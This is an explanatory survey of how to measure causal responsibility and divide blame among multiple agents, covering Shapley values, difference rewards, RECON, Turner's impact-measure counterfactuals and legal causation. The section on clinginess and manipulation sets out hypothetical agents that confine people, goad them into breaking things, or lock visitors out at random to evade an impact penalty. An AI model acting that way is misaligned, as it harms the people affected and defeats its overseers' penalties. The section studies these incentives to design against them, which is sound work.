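Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes by how close each came to making the difference. An event that is not a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition gets a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause, let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on it. Its degree of responsibility is then

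$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So $k$ is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so $k$ is 0 for each of the six winning voters, who have a degree of 1, while the five losing voters have a degree of 0.

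In *Two Spills*, the first robot's spill becomes decisive once we imagine that the second robot spilled nothing. That is one change, so each robot gets 1/2. In *Second Robot*, B gets 0 because it is not a cause. A gets 1 if we may hold fixed that B did not hit the vase, because this changes no variable from its actual value. If we rule out a situation in which B sets out and misses with nothing in its way, we have to keep B in its dock instead, which is one change, so A gets 1/2.

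These numbers add up to about 1.83 for the 11–0 vote and to 6 for the 6–5 vote, so they are not shares of a whole. They make more sense as a measure of how fragile an outcome is. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to check fault tolerance. For example, if each of three components can keep a system running by itself, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two.

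Halpern later called the definition naive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, both back the winner, and either may split their votes. The larger voter's responsibility is 1. The smaller voter's is 1/2, because their votes would be decisive if the larger voter split 4–4. It would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger voter had a thousand. Halpern considers giving variables different weights, or using $1/2^k$ so that responsibility falls faster as $k$ grows. He also considers counting how many changes would make a vote decisive. Three of the larger voter's eight possible changes would make the smaller voter's votes decisive, so the smaller voter's responsibility would be 3/8. He cites experiments suggesting that people consider both how many changes are necessary and how many ways there are to make them.

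### Removing one agent at a time

Engineers who train teams of agents face a similar problem with credit. The team earns one reward, but each agent has to learn from its own part in it. A *difference reward* compares the team's result with the result after removing one agent, or after replacing its act with a default:

$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i}, c_i).$$

$G$ is the team's result, $a$ is the list of everyone's acts, $a_{-i}$ is that list without agent $i$'s act, and $c_i$ is the default. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this kind of reward "wonderful life". *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) explains the name by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

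Agent $i$ has no influence on the second term, so if changing its act raises its difference reward by 3 points, the team's result rises by 3 points too. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents' activity, which makes it easier for an agent to learn the effects of its own acts.

For a side effect, let $G$ be the amount of harm. The difference reward then applies the inaction baseline to each agent in turn, so both robots get 0 in *Two Spills* and in *Second Robot*. It can also overcount harm. If the fish died only because both robots spilled their fluid, removing either robot would save them, so each robot would get the whole harm, counting it twice.

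*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) reports a simulated task in which a method called *marginal contribution* assigned too much total blame in some cases and too little in others. The method blames each agent for the amount by which the team would have done better if that agent alone had chosen the best policy. Four agents kept choosing the upper of two levels, and the team lost a point at each step because too few were on the lower level. Each of the four got the whole blame when one agent on the lower level would have been enough, but none got any when two were needed.

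Difference rewards can be noisy and take a lot of computation in teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses counterfactual credit to discourage agents from relying on their teammates' work. Regenerating a long text for every removed agent takes too much computation, so the method builds comparisons that need less, often from text the system has already sampled. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team where several agents examine regions of a scan and another writes the final report. Removing each regional agent's findings in turn gave a noisy estimate of its contribution, and training all the agents on one shared reward worked better.

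### Averaging over orders of joining

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, considers every combination of agents. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and that each gets a charge for the harm its arrival adds. An agent's Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the harm when only the agents in group $S$ act as they did, and there are $n$ agents in the set $N$, then

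$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before agent $i$.

In *Two Spills*, whichever robot joins first kills the fish, and the other adds nothing. Each robot comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 of the side effect.

*MACIE* (2025), which uses the value to explain the behaviour of groups of agents, lists four properties behind its appeal:

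- The shares add up to the whole.
- Agents that contribute equally get equal shares.
- An agent that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- An agent's share of two separate harms is the sum of its shares of each.

No other rule has all four.

In *Second Robot*, however, the Shapley value gives A and B 1/2 each, although only A touched the vase. The formula uses only the final outcome for each combination of robots, so it ignores the collision, which is the only difference between this case and *Two Spills*. A designer could first use a definition of actual cause to exclude B, then divide the harm among the remaining robots. That would give A the whole charge, but any mistakes in the definition would carry over into the division.

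The exact calculation also grows quickly with the number of agents. With 700 agents there are more than $10^{210}$ groups to consider, so a designer would have to estimate the value from a random sample of orders.

### Dividing a chance of harm

If outcomes are random, $v(S)$ can be a probability of harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction, where they crash only if neither stops. Neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with 0.6.

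The chance of a crash is therefore 1 if both drive on and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake. If only the first drives on, the chance is 0.6, and if only the second does, it is 0.2. The Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64,$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24.$$

The first car gets more because it was more likely to be able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained whatever the cars did. In *Door*, the same method assigns the robot 0.1, the general effect of opening the door, and attributes the other 0.4 to nobody.

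The Shapley value does not avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, because the shares depend on what we assume about agents outside the group $S$. Mu and Najib assume that those agents do whatever makes the harm least likely, so a third car parked nearby would also get a share if it could have blocked the road in time. In *MACIE*, outside agents instead follow a baseline policy. If that policy is to do nothing, and a car that does nothing never brakes, the cars crash in every combination and neither car gets any responsibility.

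### Blame assignment for robots

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that are harmless alone but cause side effects together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves might block a narrow corridor that people need to use. In the paper's method, RECON, each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates one penalty for the robots' joint behaviour, and RECON divides it among them. The robots then plan again, putting their tasks first and reducing their own penalties where they can.

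Let $P(s)$ be the joint penalty in state $s$ and $P^*$ the largest penalty possible in any state. RECON looks at other reachable states that differ from $s$ only in the shared features robot $i$ controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Let $m_i$ be the lowest penalty among those states. The robot's blame $B_i$ is

$$b_i = \tfrac12\big(P^* + \epsilon + P(s) - m_i\big), \qquad B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,P(s),$$

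where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The shares always add up to the joint penalty, and a robot that could have reduced the penalty more gets a larger share.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings. In the first, underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, which several robots together could damage. In the second, kitchen robots cooked soup and had to keep food away from the rubbish bins. The third was the warehouse. They compared RECON with three alternatives: robots that ignored side effects, a version of difference rewards, and a "considerate" reward that combined each robot's task reward with a term for the joint penalty.

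In tests with 25 robots, the robots were ranked by blame and only those with the most blame replanned. This reduced side effects while leaving most of the robots unchanged. In further tests, where half the robots replanned, RECON produced lower penalties than the alternatives in all three settings. With 100 robots, RECON took 4 minutes for the coral task, 12 for the warehouse and 205 for the kitchen, somewhat longer than difference rewards took.

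Another test of the coral task used two real robots and a version of RECON that learned from examples to predict penalties in new situations. These robots encountered 10.33% of the side-effect states, compared with 40.33% for robots that ignored side effects, 38.86% with difference rewards and 46.83% with the considerate reward. The improvement is large, but some of it may come from the learned predictions rather than the blame formula. The difference-reward baseline was also unusual because it compared the actual penalty with the highest one the robot could have caused, whereas RECON uses the lowest.

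RECON can assign part of the penalty to a robot that could not have reduced the side effect, and these tests would not reveal this flaw. Suppose that the actual penalty and the largest possible penalty are both 10. One robot could have averted the whole side effect by itself, and another could not have reduced it at all. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the first robot has $b_1 = \tfrac12(10+10-0)=10$ and the second has $b_2=\tfrac12(10+10-10)=5$. RECON therefore assigns 6.67 to the first robot and 3.33, a third of the penalty, to the second. If there were nine robots like the second, they would together receive 8.18 and the first robot would receive only 1.82.

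The charge comes from $P^*$, which the formula adds to every robot's score to keep the scores from becoming negative. This happens to help in *Two Spills*, where neither robot could have saved the fish alone, so a difference reward charges them nothing, while RECON charges each half. But if a third robot sat in its dock throughout, it could not have saved the fish either, and RECON would charge each of the three a third, while the Shapley value would charge the idle robot nothing.

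### Whether causation comes in degrees

RECON and the Shapley value divide a penalty, but it is less clear whether one robot can be more of a cause than another. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *Degrees of Causation* that it can. They start from the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. An act is either necessary to a particular set or not, but it can be necessary to several sets, and counting them gives its overall contribution.

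In one example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though any two of them could have done it. Each walker is necessary to two of the three sufficient pairs, and nobody is necessary to the set of all three. Each walker therefore has a count of two, and dividing that by the total of six gives each a share of one third. This calculation is a form of the *normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index*, a measure of voting power.

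The measures disagree more when contributions are unequal. Suppose one robot spills 2 litres of fluid into a pond, two others spill 1 litre each, and 3 litres are enough to kill the fish. The large spill is necessary to three sufficient sets, because it can combine with either small spill or with both. Each small spill is necessary to only one, so Braham and van Hees's measure gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If we counted only sets in which every spill is necessary, which Braham and van Hees argue against, the shares would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

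In the table, the harm is set to 1 in every case. For *Second Robot*, the inputs to Braham and van Hees's measure are only the robots' acts, not which robot hit the vase.

| Measure | Each robot in *Two Spills* | A and B in *Second Robot* | The 2-litre spill | Each 1-litre spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
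| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| RECON | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

This kind of disagreement is one reason Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) reject degrees of causation in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. They contrast measures of how necessary a cause was with measures of how close it came to being sufficient. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire, but a careless smoker might have started one anyway. Oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because no fire could have started without it. But the lightning was much closer to sufficient, since forests are full of oxygen and rarely burn. Baron and colleagues see no clear reason to call either measure the true degree of causation.

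The philosopher Alex Kaiserman, who wrote the thesis *Cause and Context* (2016), takes an intermediate position. As Baron and colleagues describe his view, several events can cause an outcome collectively, just as several people can surround a tree. It makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded the tree more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it. Likewise, one event can contribute more than another to causing an outcome without being more of a cause.

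Whether causation comes in degrees matters in the ethics of war, where some philosophers argue that civilians are not legitimate targets because they contribute so little to an unjust war. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, questions whether a causal contribution can be small. *More of a Cause?* (2019) argues that causation only appears to come in degrees.

Psychological experiments do not settle the matter. When researchers ask people how strongly they agree that one event caused another, many choose the middle of the scale. Baron and colleagues cite a 2022 study by O'Neill and others in which people were less confident about these middle answers than about answers at the ends, so they may have chosen the middle because they were unsure whether the event was a cause at all.

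Baron and colleagues think we can distribute blame without degrees of causation. They discuss Sartorio's example of three people who each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the lake, all of the second's evaporates, and only a drop of the third's remains. The first person is more culpable than the third, but we can explain this by saying that the first caused more pollution, not that the first was more of a cause.

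This explanation works well for pollution, which we can divide into litres. It is harder to apply to the three unequal spills, because each fish either dies or survives, and no robot killed a larger part of it than the others did. Braham and van Hees were especially interested in harms like this. A critic could still divide the blame by litres or by the number of sufficient sets, without calling either a degree of causation. A designer only needs a suitable quantity for the penalty, and can choose one without deciding whether causation has degrees.

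### Acts that are wrong as part of a set

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit judges the acts together instead of dividing the harm first. He imagines two people who shoot someone at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, because the victim would have died from the other shot anyway. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. By the same reasoning, both robots in *Two Spills* acted wrongly, although each has a difference reward of zero.

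His argument also covers acts whose effects are too small to notice. He describes a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of one button, but together the torturers cause severe pain. If we considered each act separately, we might excuse all of them.

To exclude bystanders, Parfit defines the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This picks out only the two people who fired. The rule is less helpful when there are many more contributors than the harm requires.

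*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who all overfish a lake, although ten would have been enough to wipe out the fish. The fish would have survived only if at least 91 fishermen had held back. Any 91 would do, so Parfit's rule does not identify a single group.

Each fisherman correctly expected the others to overfish, so a comparison of his own options gives him almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blame of the whole group. They ask how much less likely the harm would have been if the fishermen had coordinated, then reduce the result if coordination would have been costly. If $\delta$ is the reduction in the chance of harm, $c$ is the extra cost and $M$ is a number that sets how much costs count, the group's blame for failing to coordinate in that way is

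$$\delta \times \frac{M-c}{M}.$$

For example, if coordination would have lowered the chance of losing the fish from 1 to 0.2, at a cost equal to a quarter of $M$, the group's blame is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The full definition uses whichever form of coordination gives the group the most blame. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among the members, so 100 identical fishermen would get 0.006 each. If the fishermen had no common language and could hardly have coordinated, the group's blame and each fisherman's share would be close to zero.

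### Whether the shares should add up

If the pond's owner wants compensation for the fish, the shares should add up to their value. Otherwise the owner would be paid too little or too much. This is a good reason to use the Shapley value to divide a bill, but someone who applies the same requirement when deciding what to do can choose badly.

Parfit gives an example of such bad advice. Four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. A fifth person will take your place if you leave. If each rescuer gets credit for an equal share of the lives saved, you get 25 for staying and 10 for leaving, which favors staying. But if you leave, all 110 people live. Counting the difference you make gives the right answer, which is to leave, because you save no extra lives by staying and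 ten by leaving.

Sharing works better when it leads several agents to change together. Suppose the fish in *Two Spills* are worth 10, and each robot could avoid spilling its fluid by taking a detour that reduces its reward by 3. If both robots plan to spill, difference rewards give neither a reason to change, because the other's fluid would kill the fish anyway. With the Shapley value, each robot expects a penalty of 5, so each prefers the detour and the fish survive. But if one robot is broken and certain to spill its fluid, the other still takes the detour even though the fish will die anyway.

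Requiring the agents' shares of blame to add up to the whole can also penalise an agent for improving the result. Suppose two robots have to move a crate. If both lift, the team earns 10. If the first lifts and the second does nothing, the team earns 0. The first robot can instead drag the crate part of the way, which earns 2 whatever the second does. Triantafyllou and colleagues measure blame by how far the team falls short of its best possible result, and use the Shapley value to divide that shortfall.

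When the second robot does nothing, the first gets a blame of 1 for lifting in vain. If the first robot drags the crate instead, the team earns 2 more points, but the first robot's blame rises to 4 because the second robot can no longer improve the result by lifting. In both cases, the two robots' blame adds up to the total shortfall, which is 10 if the first robot lifts (1 for the first and 9 for the second) and 8 if it drags (4 each).

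Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. No method can always divide the whole shortfall, blame equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents who make no difference, and never increase an agent's blame for a policy that improves the team's result. They also found the conflict in a simulated grid with two agents, one of which could override the other's moves. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent's blame was not lowest when it used an accurate model of its partner, even though the accurate model produced the best result.

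One proposed compromise is *average participation*. For each group of agents, this method calculates how much the group could have improved the result and divides that amount equally among the members who can make a difference to some group. It then averages over all groups. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall, and the method satisfies a weaker version of the condition about improvements. But it often leaves blame unassigned, and it assigned much less in the four-agent task when more agents had to coordinate.

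A designer who has to estimate the agents' policies from limited data has another reason to leave some blame unassigned. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiments, using a single best estimate typically gave some agents too much blame. They suggest calculating each agent's blame under every plausible set of policies and using the lowest result. As long as the true policies are among those considered, no agent gets more blame than it would if the designer knew them, but the total blame assigned falls as the uncertainty grows.

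## Side effects that come about through other agents' choices

Neither robot in *Two Spills* changes what the other does. Often, though, an agent's act leads to harm only because someone responds to it. For example, a robot moves a vase to a low table, and a visitor knocks it off.

In 2018 Alex Turner, who later worked on attainable utility preservation, asked at what point a person can say they did not start a forest fire. The person might have lit it, persuaded someone else to light it, unintentionally provoked someone into lighting it, or done something trivial that led to it through a long chain of accidents. In each case, an agent that could foresee the fire would have chosen a world that contains it.

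If an agent incurs a penalty for everything that follows from its acts, it has a reason to control everyone else. Turner called such an agent *clingy* because it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. But an agent that incurs no penalty for how other people react has a reason to do its damage through them.

### Turner's three counterfactuals

Turner looked for a comparison that isolates the machine's own effects. In this setup, a person and a machine act in the same environment, either can do nothing, and the machine can predict everything. Let $E(h, m)$ be the set of side effects that occur if the person follows plan $h$ and the machine follows plan $m$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing.

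If the machine and the other agent each make a single choice at the same moment, the inaction baseline is enough to define the machine's side effects, which are those in $E(h, m)$ that are not in $E(h, \varnothing)$.

Now suppose they act over several rounds, with a fixed panel of buttons that always do the same things. The person can see what the machine does and change plans. Let $h_m$ be what the person does after seeing the machine follow $m$. Turner proposed penalising the effects in

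$$E(h_m, m) \setminus E(h_m, \varnothing).$$

In the second term, the machine does nothing, but the person acts as if the machine had followed its plan. If the machine presses a button that sounds a buzzer, and the annoyed person presses another button that smashes a vase, the vase breaks in both terms, so the machine incurs no penalty for it.

This fails when one party's actions change what the other can do. Suppose the machine pushes a vase within the person's reach and the person decides to break it. In the second term, the person reaches for the vase, but the machine never moved it, so it survives. The machine is then penalized for the person's decision, which is what Turner wanted to avoid.

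Turner's third comparison therefore measures what the machine's latest act adds at each step, like the stepwise inaction baseline, and leaves out the person's later reactions. By the time the person breaks the vase, the vase is within reach whether or not the machine pauses at that step.

Turner counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same time, when the machine completes its plan. Without this condition, a machine that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it would count as having broken the vase, because the vase would break if the machine stopped after the push.

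The method assumes the machine can identify every other agent. Krakovna suggested replacing the person's policy with that of the whole environment, because things other than people can also react to what the machine does.

### Clinginess and manipulation

Krakovna also pointed out that ignoring people's reactions gives the agent an incentive to manipulate them. Turner agreed that the measure becomes useless if the agent can get a person to do harmful things on its behalf, for example by threatening them. He concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum, from those that make the agent clingy to those that treat people as incorruptible.

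Krakovna was less sure about clinginess, because confining people is itself a large change from a world where the agent did nothing. A penalty that covers people's reactions might instead teach the agent not to influence them unduly. She thought the conflict might really be between manipulation and offsetting, since under the inaction baseline an agent that saves everyone from an asteroid has a reason to undo the rescue. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating this incentive. He also doubted the baseline, because the designers of an AI that did nothing would probably decide it did not work and build another.

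A small example suggests that a penalty can discourage both clinginess and manipulation. Suppose a robot has to move a vase from a shelf to a table, which raises the chance that a visitor breaks it from 0.10 to 0.12. The robot could also lock the visitor out, which lowers the chance to 0, or goad the visitor into breaking the vase, which raises the chance to 0.60.

| What the penalty covers | Move the vase | Move it and lock the visitor out | Move it and goad the visitor |
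|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the visitor does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Increases in the chance of breakage | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Any change in the chance of breakage | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the penalty ignores the visitor's reactions, the robot can goad the visitor without penalty. If it counts only increases, the robot does best by locking the visitor out. Counting changes in both directions favours moving the vase instead. As before, the robot could evade this last penalty by locking the visitor out on random days, unless the comparison keeps the chance events the same.

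The larger problem is that the penalty also discourages honest help, because help changes what people do. If the robot warns the visitor that the vase is fragile, and this lowers the chance of breakage to 0.02, its penalty rises from 0.02 to 0.08. A threat with the same effect on the visitor would get the same penalty. So the designer can avoid the trade-off between clinginess and manipulation here, but only by discouraging useful influence too. To avoid penalizing the warning, the designer has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Turner came to suspect that this was necessary, because he saw no value-free way to distinguish forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which they decide to break it.

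### Free choices in law

Courts regularly decide whether a later person's choice breaks the causal chain from an earlier person's act to the harm. Hart and Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, held that it normally does if the later act is free, deliberate and informed. In the English case *R v Kennedy*, a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the first man's manslaughter conviction in 2007 because the other man had freely chosen to inject the drug.

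A choice is not free in this sense if the person makes it under threat, and it is not informed if someone has deceived them. A penalty based on this rule would give an agent no reason to police people's free choices, and it would still cover the vase broken at gunpoint. But it would not cover persuasion by true statements, because the person persuaded still chooses freely. Criminal law deals with much of this persuasion through separate rules on encouraging or assisting a crime, without having to call the persuader a cause. An impact measure that borrowed only the causal rule would leave such persuasion unpenalized.

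The rule also has exceptions that depend on people's duties. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator went out and left a client's front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The thief chose freely, but the court held the decorator liable because his duty of care included keeping thieves out. A delivery robot that leaves a door open is much like the decorator. The law therefore offers no way to decide what an agent caused without first deciding what it should have done.

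### Acts that depend on what an agent knows

We can ask what a robot knew when it acted, even though it is unclear whether a robot following a fixed policy ever chooses freely. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) model a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which is an MDP with several agents that each see only part of the environment. Under its policy, each agent chooses actions based only on its *information state*, a summary of what it has seen and done.

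The paper turns this process into a structural causal model by giving every state, observation, information state and action its own equation and noise term. Because the policies are now equations, we can change one agent's action and work out how the others would have responded. The paper proposes two conditions that an actual cause should meet in such a model.

The first is *counterfactual eligibility*. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and uses the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the victim would still have died, because the assassin would have used the second chance. If we apply the but-for test to sets of acts, the cause is therefore the poisoning together with the later restraint. It is odd to blame the restraint, since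 the assassin held back only because the water was already poisoned.

Under counterfactual eligibility, an act can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Otherwise the act belongs in the witness. Here the poisoning is the cause, and the witness is that the assassin also leaves the water alone at the second chance to poison it.

The second condition, *actual cause-witness minimality*, requires that the cause and its witness together contain nothing unnecessary. In a variant of the bodyguard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine, killing the victim. The assassin would have poisoned whichever drink was unprotected. Halpern's modified definition still counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because the victim lives if we hold the poison in the wine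 fixed and move the antidote there. The new condition excludes this cause because changing only the assassin's act, so that the poison goes into the water with the antidote, is enough to save the victim. Ranking possibilities by normality does not help, because a watching assassin would not normally poison the protected drink, and excluding that possibility leaves the death with no cause.

The paper's own definition meets both conditions. It starts with a smallest set of acts that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An act in this set is part of the cause if the information it was based on would have been the same under those changes, and part of the witness otherwise.

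In *Second Robot*, this makes the verdict depend on whether B can see A. Suppose each robot decides once whether to set out, and B decides just after A. The vase survives only if both decisions change. If B cannot see A, B has the same information whether or not A sets out, so the two decisions together are the cause, as in *Two Spills*. If B can see A, B would have had different information if A had stayed in its dock, so B's decision moves into the witness and A alone is the cause. It is hard to see why this should matter if B would have set out in either case. The definition considers only the agents' acts, so it misses the real difference, which is that only A hit an intact vase.

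### Responsibility in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues also modify Chockler and Halpern's measure of degree of responsibility. In their version, an agent's degree is the number of its acts in a cause divided by the total number of acts in the cause and witness, using whichever cause gives the highest result. The assassin with a second chance gets 1/2, because one act is in the cause and another is in the witness. An assassin who would never have tried again gets 1.

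To remove this advantage, they ignore the agent's own acts in the witness. They also average over all the causes instead of using only one:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_c b_c\, (m_c / k_c)}{\sum_c b_c}.$$

For each pair $c$ of a cause and its witness, $m_c$ is the number of agent $i$'s acts in the cause, and $k_c$ is the number of acts in the cause and witness, excluding agent $i$'s acts in the witness. The designer chooses the weight $b_c$. Both assassins now get a value of 1.

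They tested these ideas on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two teams of two players bid cards for a series of prizes, and the team with the higher total bid wins each prize. They asked which of one team's plays had caused it to lose or draw. Even in a simple game, the result can have many causes. In one scoreless draw with five cards each, they found 19 pairs of causes and witnesses.

In games with six cards each, the team makes 12 plays. In at least half of these games, Halpern's modified definition included two or more plays that violated counterfactual eligibility, and the but-for test included three or more. In most games, at least four of the 13 or more causes under Halpern's definition violated the second condition.

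In the game with the largest change, correcting for the violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined total of 50% to 112%, depending on the method. Typical changes may be much smaller. These figures also measure disagreement with the paper's own conditions, and someone who thinks the bodyguard's choice was a cause would not count every violation as an error.

Trying every combination of plays to find all the causes soon becomes impractical. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, developed a faster search that builds sets of changes one act at a time. It spends more effort on branches where it has already found high responsibility, and drops any set that contains a smaller one already known to change the outcome. In the card game Euchre with ten cards per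 player, it found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated moves, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion.

That result assumes the noise is known. When it is not, the method samples ten sets of noise values that fit the record and averages the results. In more than 75% of runs, the average came within 0.25 of the correct degree for every agent. More computing time would not remove the remaining error, because the record of a game often fits several sets of noise values that give different answers.

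### Effects through agents and through the environment

These methods show which acts were causes, but not how much of an act's effect came about through other agents. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure this by comparing three versions of the same occasion, all with the same noise:

1. In the *alternative run*, the agent acts differently and everyone responds.
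2. In the *actual run*, everything happens as it did.
3. In the *mixed run*, the agent's act is the actual one, but a chosen group of agents later do what they would have done in the alternative run. All other agents do what they actually did.

The *agent-specific effect* for the chosen group is the expected value of the outcome $Y$ in the mixed run minus its actual value.

For example, suppose a robot leaves a door open, and a passer-by sees it, comes in and knocks over a vase. The passer-by would not have come in if the door had been shut, but was certain to knock over the vase once inside. If nobody had come in, the vase would have survived with probability 0.9 with the door shut and 0.6 with it open, because of the draught. Let $Y$ be 1 if the vase survives and 0 if it breaks.

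Shutting the door would have raised the chance of survival from 0 to 0.9. In the mixed run the door is open but the passer-by stays out, so the chance is 0.6. The effect through the passer-by is therefore 0.6, and the remaining 0.3 is the effect through the environment. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, this division takes the general form

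$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{alt}}] - Y = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mixed}}] - Y\big)}_{\text{through agents}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{alt}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{mixed}}]\big)}_{\text{through the environment}},$$

where every agent is in the chosen group. The two parts always add up to the total, because the mixed run cancels out.

The passer-by and the draught can each break the vase, so how we divide the effect between them depends on which we remove first. The formula removes the passer-by first, but the opposite order seems equally reasonable. In that order, we measure the environment's part by shutting the door while the passer-by comes in anyway. The vase then breaks for certain, so the environmental effect is 0 and we attribute the whole 0.9 to the passer-by.

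The calculation also needs an assumption about the noise, and Triantafyllou and colleagues use *noise monotonicity*. Under this assumption, the possible values of each variable have an order, and more noise never produces a lower value. The single gust in *Door* satisfies this assumption. Any MDP fits some model of this kind, but someone has to choose the order. In a test where the correct order was known, using a wrong one could make the estimates much less accurate.

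In the main experiment, an AI recommended treatments for simulated sepsis patients, and a clinician could override it. The analysis covered cases where treatment failed and a different recommendation would have given the patient at least an 80% better chance of success. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly often, nearly 40% of these alternative recommendations had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. They would have helped largely by prompting the clinician to act differently, so crediting the AI with finding a better treatment would be misleading. When the clinician always followed the AI, the effect through the clinician fell to zero, as it should, but an older measure, which follows effects along selected paths in a causal graph, was still positive.

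The decomposition paper examines one failed treatment. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. About 0.37 of this came through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.45 through the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues used the Shapley value to divide the 0.37 between them and assigned the larger share to the AI. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses might deserve only 73.5% of the blame for the original decision.

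Another experiment shows that an agent's share of an effect may not match its share of responsibility. A language model acting as planner told two robots which coloured objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers changed one robot's choice from a pink object to a green one, the planner sent that robot to the green destination. None of the effect was attributed to the planner, because its words change nothing unless the robot moves. When the researchers instead changed the planner's original instruction, the total effect was the same, and all of it came through the robot that obeyed. This correctly describes how the effect travelled, but if an agent causes harm by giving orders, it would be a mistake to hold only the agents who obeyed responsible for the part that travelled through them.

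A designer could use the decomposition to penalise the two parts differently, for example by giving less weight to effects through people. The decomposition would not show the designer which reactions to excuse the robot for, because the effect through a visitor can be the same whether the robot threatened the visitor or left a door open.

### Finding the mistake in a team of language models

Developers face a practical version of this problem when a team of language-model agents fails and they want to know which agent's mistake to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 such systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

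The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On a mature hand-built system, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. These results are for models available in early 2025, including OpenAI's o1. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is a weaker test, because a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

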